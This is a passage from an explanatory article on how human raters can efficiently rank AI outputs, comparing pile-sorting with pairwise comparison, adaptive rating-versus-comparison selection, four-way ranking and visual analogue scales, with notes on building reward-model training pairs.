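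Even so, the two-stage design should save a lot of time. If outputs are 300 words long and the rater rereads a fifth of an output each time it comes back, comparing all pairs would take just over four hours of reading. The two-stage design would take about 90 minutes, assuming the rater looks back at each output twice during sorting. If the pairs are so close that the rater rereads half of each output, the two-stage design would take almost two and a half hours.

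The advantage over algorithmic sorting is less clear. Merge sort needs at most 119 pairs for 30 outputs and no placements, so a design with 30 placements and 91 pairs takes less effort only if placing an output is at least slightly easier than judging a pair. The combined design does give some protection against errors, because each output is compared with every other output in its pile, and one wrong choice among these similar outputs has a limited effect on the ranking.

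### When an output is in the wrong pile

Comparing pairs within piles can't correct the mistake of putting an output in the wrong pile. If the rater puts output 3 in the fourth pile, it will beat everything there and still finish 18th, below 15 outputs that are worse. Tau remains high, at 0.931, but one of the three best outputs is now in the bottom half of the ranking. The rater can't detect the mistake from output 3's wins, because the best output in any pile would also win all its comparisons.

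To repair this, the rater orders each pile and then compares its last two outputs with the first two of the next pile. This takes four comparisons at each of the four boundaries between piles, or 16 in all. An output that beats both outputs from the pile above continues upwards, and one that loses to both from the pile below continues downwards.

In our example, output 3 beats outputs 17 and 18 at the end of the third pile. The rater can then place it among the 15 outputs above those two with four more judgements, by halving the list each time. The whole repair takes 20 pairs. The piles now hold five, six, six, seven and six outputs, which makes 76 pairs within piles, so the total is 96 pairs and 30 placements.

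The check can miss errors because it covers only two outputs on each side of the boundary. If three good outputs land in the same low pile, the third won't be compared across the boundary until the first two have moved up, so the rater should repeat the check wherever something has moved. A mistake in the first halving step could also leave output 3 far too low.

### Rating first, then comparing

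*Human-powered Sorts and Joins* (Marcus, Wu and colleagues, 2011) tested a two-stage design with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers rated pictures in the first stage, rather than sorting AI outputs into piles, and compared pictures in the second. The study is still useful here because it tried several ways of choosing which pictures to compare.

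The workers used two interfaces:

- **Comparison** showed a group of five items and asked the worker to number them in order, with ties allowed. Each group supplied ten pairs. At least five workers judged every pair, the majority decided it, and the program ranked items by their wins.
- **Rating** asked for a score from 1 to 7 for each item, with ten random items at the top of the page to give an idea of the range. The program averaged five workers' scores.

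The hybrid started with the ratings, then repeatedly picked five items from the resulting list and sent them to the comparison interface.

In the main test, workers ordered 40 squares by size, so the correct order was known.

| Method | Tasks | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 8 | 0.78 |
| Rating, then comparison | 8, plus fewer than 30 | above 0.95 |
| Comparison | 78 | 1.00 |

Marcus and colleagues say the hybrid gives similar accuracy at less than a third of the cost of comparison. The counts in the table don't establish that, since 8 tasks plus almost 30 would be nearly half of the 78 for comparison. The table also lists tasks rather than minutes, and ordering five squares may take longer than rating five.

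#### Which items should the second stage compare?

The hybrid did better when it moved down the list six places at a time, starting again at the top when it reached the end, than when it picked the items whose order was least certain. The uncertainty version picked groups of five neighbours whose ratings overlapped most, given how much the workers had disagreed about each item. It fixed small local mistakes but didn't systematically move squares that were far from their correct places.

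Moving five places at a time also did badly. Because 40 is a multiple of 5, every pass compared the same eight groups, so a square in the wrong group could never leave it. An output in the wrong pile has the same problem. With steps of six, the groups changed on each pass, and a misplaced square could move a little further each time.

For AI outputs, this suggests that the second stage should include comparisons across pile boundaries even when the rater feels sure of the piles, because a rater who confidently misplaced an output won't flag it as uncertain.

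#### When the order is a matter of opinion

Marcus and colleagues also had workers order 27 pictures, mostly of animals, by adult size. Twenty rounds of comparison raised the hybrid's tau-b from 0.76 to 0.90. The reference order came from the comparison interface, so these figures measure agreement between two methods and aren't an independent measure of accuracy.

The workers then ordered the same pictures by how dangerous the animals were and how much they belonged on Saturn. As the question became vaguer, workers agreed less with each other, and the rating order agreed less with the comparison order. Samples of ten items gave a good estimate of both kinds of agreement. A developer with 100 outputs could therefore try both methods on ten of them first. If the raters hardly agree on those ten, more comparisons may not produce a meaningful order.

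### Choosing the best few on a budget

A developer who only wants the best two of 40 outputs doesn't need to rank the rest. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes a program for this purpose that chooses, after each rater's response, whether to ask for another thumbs-up/thumbs-down rating or a pairwise comparison. All the paper's results come from simulated raters.

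The method assumes that every output has a hidden value. The chances of each answer are

P(A beats B) = Φ(β₁ × (a − b))

P(A gets a thumbs-up) = Φ(β₀ × (a − t))

where a and b are the values of A and B, and t is the value at which a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are equally likely. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, and β₁ and β₀ set how precise comparisons and ratings are. The comparison formula works much like the Bradley–Terry model, with a slightly different curve.

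The main simulations assumed that a rating is right 75% of the time for a random output, and that a comparison is right 85% of the time for a random pair. They also assumed that a comparison takes two or three times as much effort as a rating.

Under these assumptions, ratings separate good outputs from bad ones but are poor at separating two good ones. For example, two outputs that are 1.5 and 2 standard deviations better than average get a thumbs-up 93% and 98% of the time. One rating of each will usually give two thumbs-ups and no information about which is better. A direct comparison picks the better one 76% of the time.

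#### How the program chooses the next question

The program keeps an estimate of each output's value and of the estimate's uncertainty. It then sets a cutoff so that, on average, the right number of outputs should exceed it. An output could be on the wrong side of the cutoff, and the loss from that mistake grows with the output's distance from the cutoff. For every possible rating and comparison, the program calculates how much the answer should reduce these expected losses, divides by the cost, and asks the question with the highest result.

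Near the end of the budget, the method switches to a simpler rule that favours questions likely to improve the current selection immediately. Simulations run beforehand determine when to switch. When the task was to select two of 40 outputs and each comparison used three units of the budget, the switch came after 95% of the budget had been used.

In that example the budget was 160 units, while comparing all 780 pairs would have required 2,340. The program used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, which it spread almost evenly at first and then concentrated on the better outputs. In the second half it gradually shifted to comparisons, mainly between outputs near the cutoff. This sequence resembles the two-stage design, although nobody had programmed it.

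#### How much did combining the two help?

Goldberger and Rudi measured the total value lost by choosing the wrong outputs. If the best three outputs are worth 10, 9 and 8, choosing the first and third instead of the first and second loses 1. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 24 combinations of set size, number to select and comparison cost.

Using only ratings lost 1.3 to 15.9 times as much value as the full method. Using only comparisons did about as well as the full method when each comparison cost two units. Raising that cost to three units increased the loss by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the full method, which could switch to ratings. Adding ratings therefore helped mainly when comparisons cost more.

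A fixed schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second, came fairly close to the full method. The full method did better in 22 of the 24 cases, by up to 29%, and the other two differences were small enough to be chance. But the program still chose which outputs to rate and compare under the fixed schedule, so a person following it without the program might do worse.

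The assumption that a comparison takes twice as much effort as a rating may not hold for AI outputs. In the image-caption study, comparing two captions took about as long as rating one, and participants judged the gesture videos faster in pairs. If comparisons are that quick, ratings probably add little. The assumption is more plausible for long texts that the rater hasn't read before, because comparing two means reading twice as much.

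Wrong assumptions about accuracy usually did limited harm, except when the simulated raters were more accurate than the program was set to assume, at 85% for ratings and 90% for comparisons. The loss was then 41% higher with 80 outputs, and 74% higher with 160, than when the program was given the true accuracies. Its assumed rate of thumbs-up for good outputs was too low, so after a few thumbs-up its estimates were too certain, and it began comparing the leaders before enough of the other outputs had been rated.

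The method also works best if it can adjust after every answer. Collecting answers in small batches raised the loss by 5% to 8%, but dividing the budget into only four rounds raised it by 31% to 145%. The method is therefore awkward for a team that sends out all its questions at once.

### Ranking four outputs at a time

Another way to combine the methods is to have raters rank a few outputs at once, then split each ranking into pairs. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that generate images and videos. The rater sees outputs from four unnamed models for the same prompt and either picks the best or ranks all four, with ties allowed. Picking the best gives three pairwise comparisons, and ranking all four gives six.

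The program estimates each model's strength and the uncertainty of that estimate, and updates both after each vote. For the next comparison, it prioritizes models that are close in strength or haven't often been compared with each other.

Li and colleagues report that their system reached a stable, correct ranking 16.3 times faster than one using Elo scores and random pairs. The figure comes from simulated votes, and it compares 716 four-way rankings with 11,692 pairs. A four-way ranking takes more work than a choice between two, so the saving in effort is smaller:

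| What we count | Elo with random pairs | K-Sort Arena | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 11,692 | 716 | 16.3 |
| Outputs shown | 23,384 | 2,864 | 8.2 |
| Pairs settled | 11,692 | 4,296 | 2.7 |

The baseline also differs in the number of outputs shown, the scoring and the choice of opponents. In a separate simulation with 50 models, Li and colleagues changed only the number of outputs, keeping the new scoring and choice of opponents. Showing four at a time was about twice as fast as showing two, and showing six brought little further gain. If ranking four outputs takes a person more than twice as long as choosing between two, showing four saves no time.

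Professors and graduate students who work on image and video generation also cast more than 1,000 votes in the system, but these were used only to build the public leaderboards, not to test the claimed speed. Li and colleagues based the design partly on the idea that people can take in several images or videos at once more easily than several texts, so the result is a weak guide to ranking four long answers. It also concerns the ranking of whole models, not of particular outputs.

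### Placing outputs along a line

Sorting outputs into piles doesn't record differences within a pile, and ranking them doesn't show how far apart they are. *The Visual Analogue Scale for Rating, Ranking and Paired-Comparison (VAS-RRP)* (Sung and Wu, 2018) describes a tool that records both. The respondent drags several items onto one line, for example from "dislike" to "like", and can keep moving them until their positions look right. No two items can share a point. Each item's rating is its distance from the left end as a share of the whole line, and the order of the items gives a ranking. The distance between two items shows how strongly the respondent prefers one to the other, without a separate judgement of each pair.

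Sung and Wu tested it in a survey of career interests, not on AI outputs. In the first study, 1,749 school students placed 54 occupations on the line, six at a time, and also rated each on a five-point scale. The line took twice as long as the scale (920 seconds versus 461) and was slightly more reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions about the same kind of interest, was 0.83 to 0.92 for the line and 0.81 to 0.91 for the scale.

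The rankings were less reliable, at 0.66 to 0.88, but Sung and Wu derived them from the positions on the line. No separate group ranked the occupations or compared them in pairs, so the study can't show how those methods would have performed. Two simulations in the same paper tested how much statistical information is lost when exact scores are reduced to categories or ranks, but they didn't measure how well people judge either.

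Seeing the items together may not improve reliability. In a second study, 246 students placed the occupations on a line one at a time, and another 251 placed them six at a time. Placing them one at a time was slightly more reliable and also faster (963 seconds versus 1,074). Neither study had a reference ranking, so it is unknown how accurately people rank items by placing them on a line.

The line could still replace the piles in a two-stage design. Say a rater places our eight answers at 0.92, 0.88, 0.71, 0.69, 0.52, 0.40, 0.22 and 0.20. Only three neighbouring pairs are less than 0.05 apart (A–B, C–D and G–H), so the rater could compare just those. Sung and Wu didn't test this, and comparing only close pairs won't catch an answer that the rater confidently placed in the wrong part of the line.

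### Matching the design to the purpose

The two-stage design with a boundary check is a sensible choice for fully ordering 30 outputs. It offers less benefit for eight short answers, because judging all 28 pairs is still manageable and protects better against a single mistake.

To find the best three of 30, the rater can ignore the order of the lower piles. Comparing every pair among the 12 outputs in the top two piles takes 66 judgements, against 15 for the top pile alone, but only the larger set can catch a top-three output that was sorted one pile too low. If several people share the work and a program can choose each question, the adaptive method is worth trying, preferably after timing a few ratings and comparisons.

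A reward model is trained on pairs, so it doesn't need a complete ranking. Placing 30 outputs correctly into five piles of six gives 360 ordered pairs, but 144 of these are between neighbouring piles, where mistakes are most likely. A developer who wants cleaner data could keep only the other 216. Those are mostly easy pairs, though, so a model that has to learn finer differences also needs some of the 75 comparisons within piles. Pairs from the same prompt should go in the same training batch, as they did for InstructGPT.

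For a coarse screen, such as removing the worst fifth of the outputs, the rater only has to sort them into piles and check one boundary. With five piles of six, the check takes four comparisons. But to remove every answer with a factual error, the rater has to check each one, including those in the top pile.
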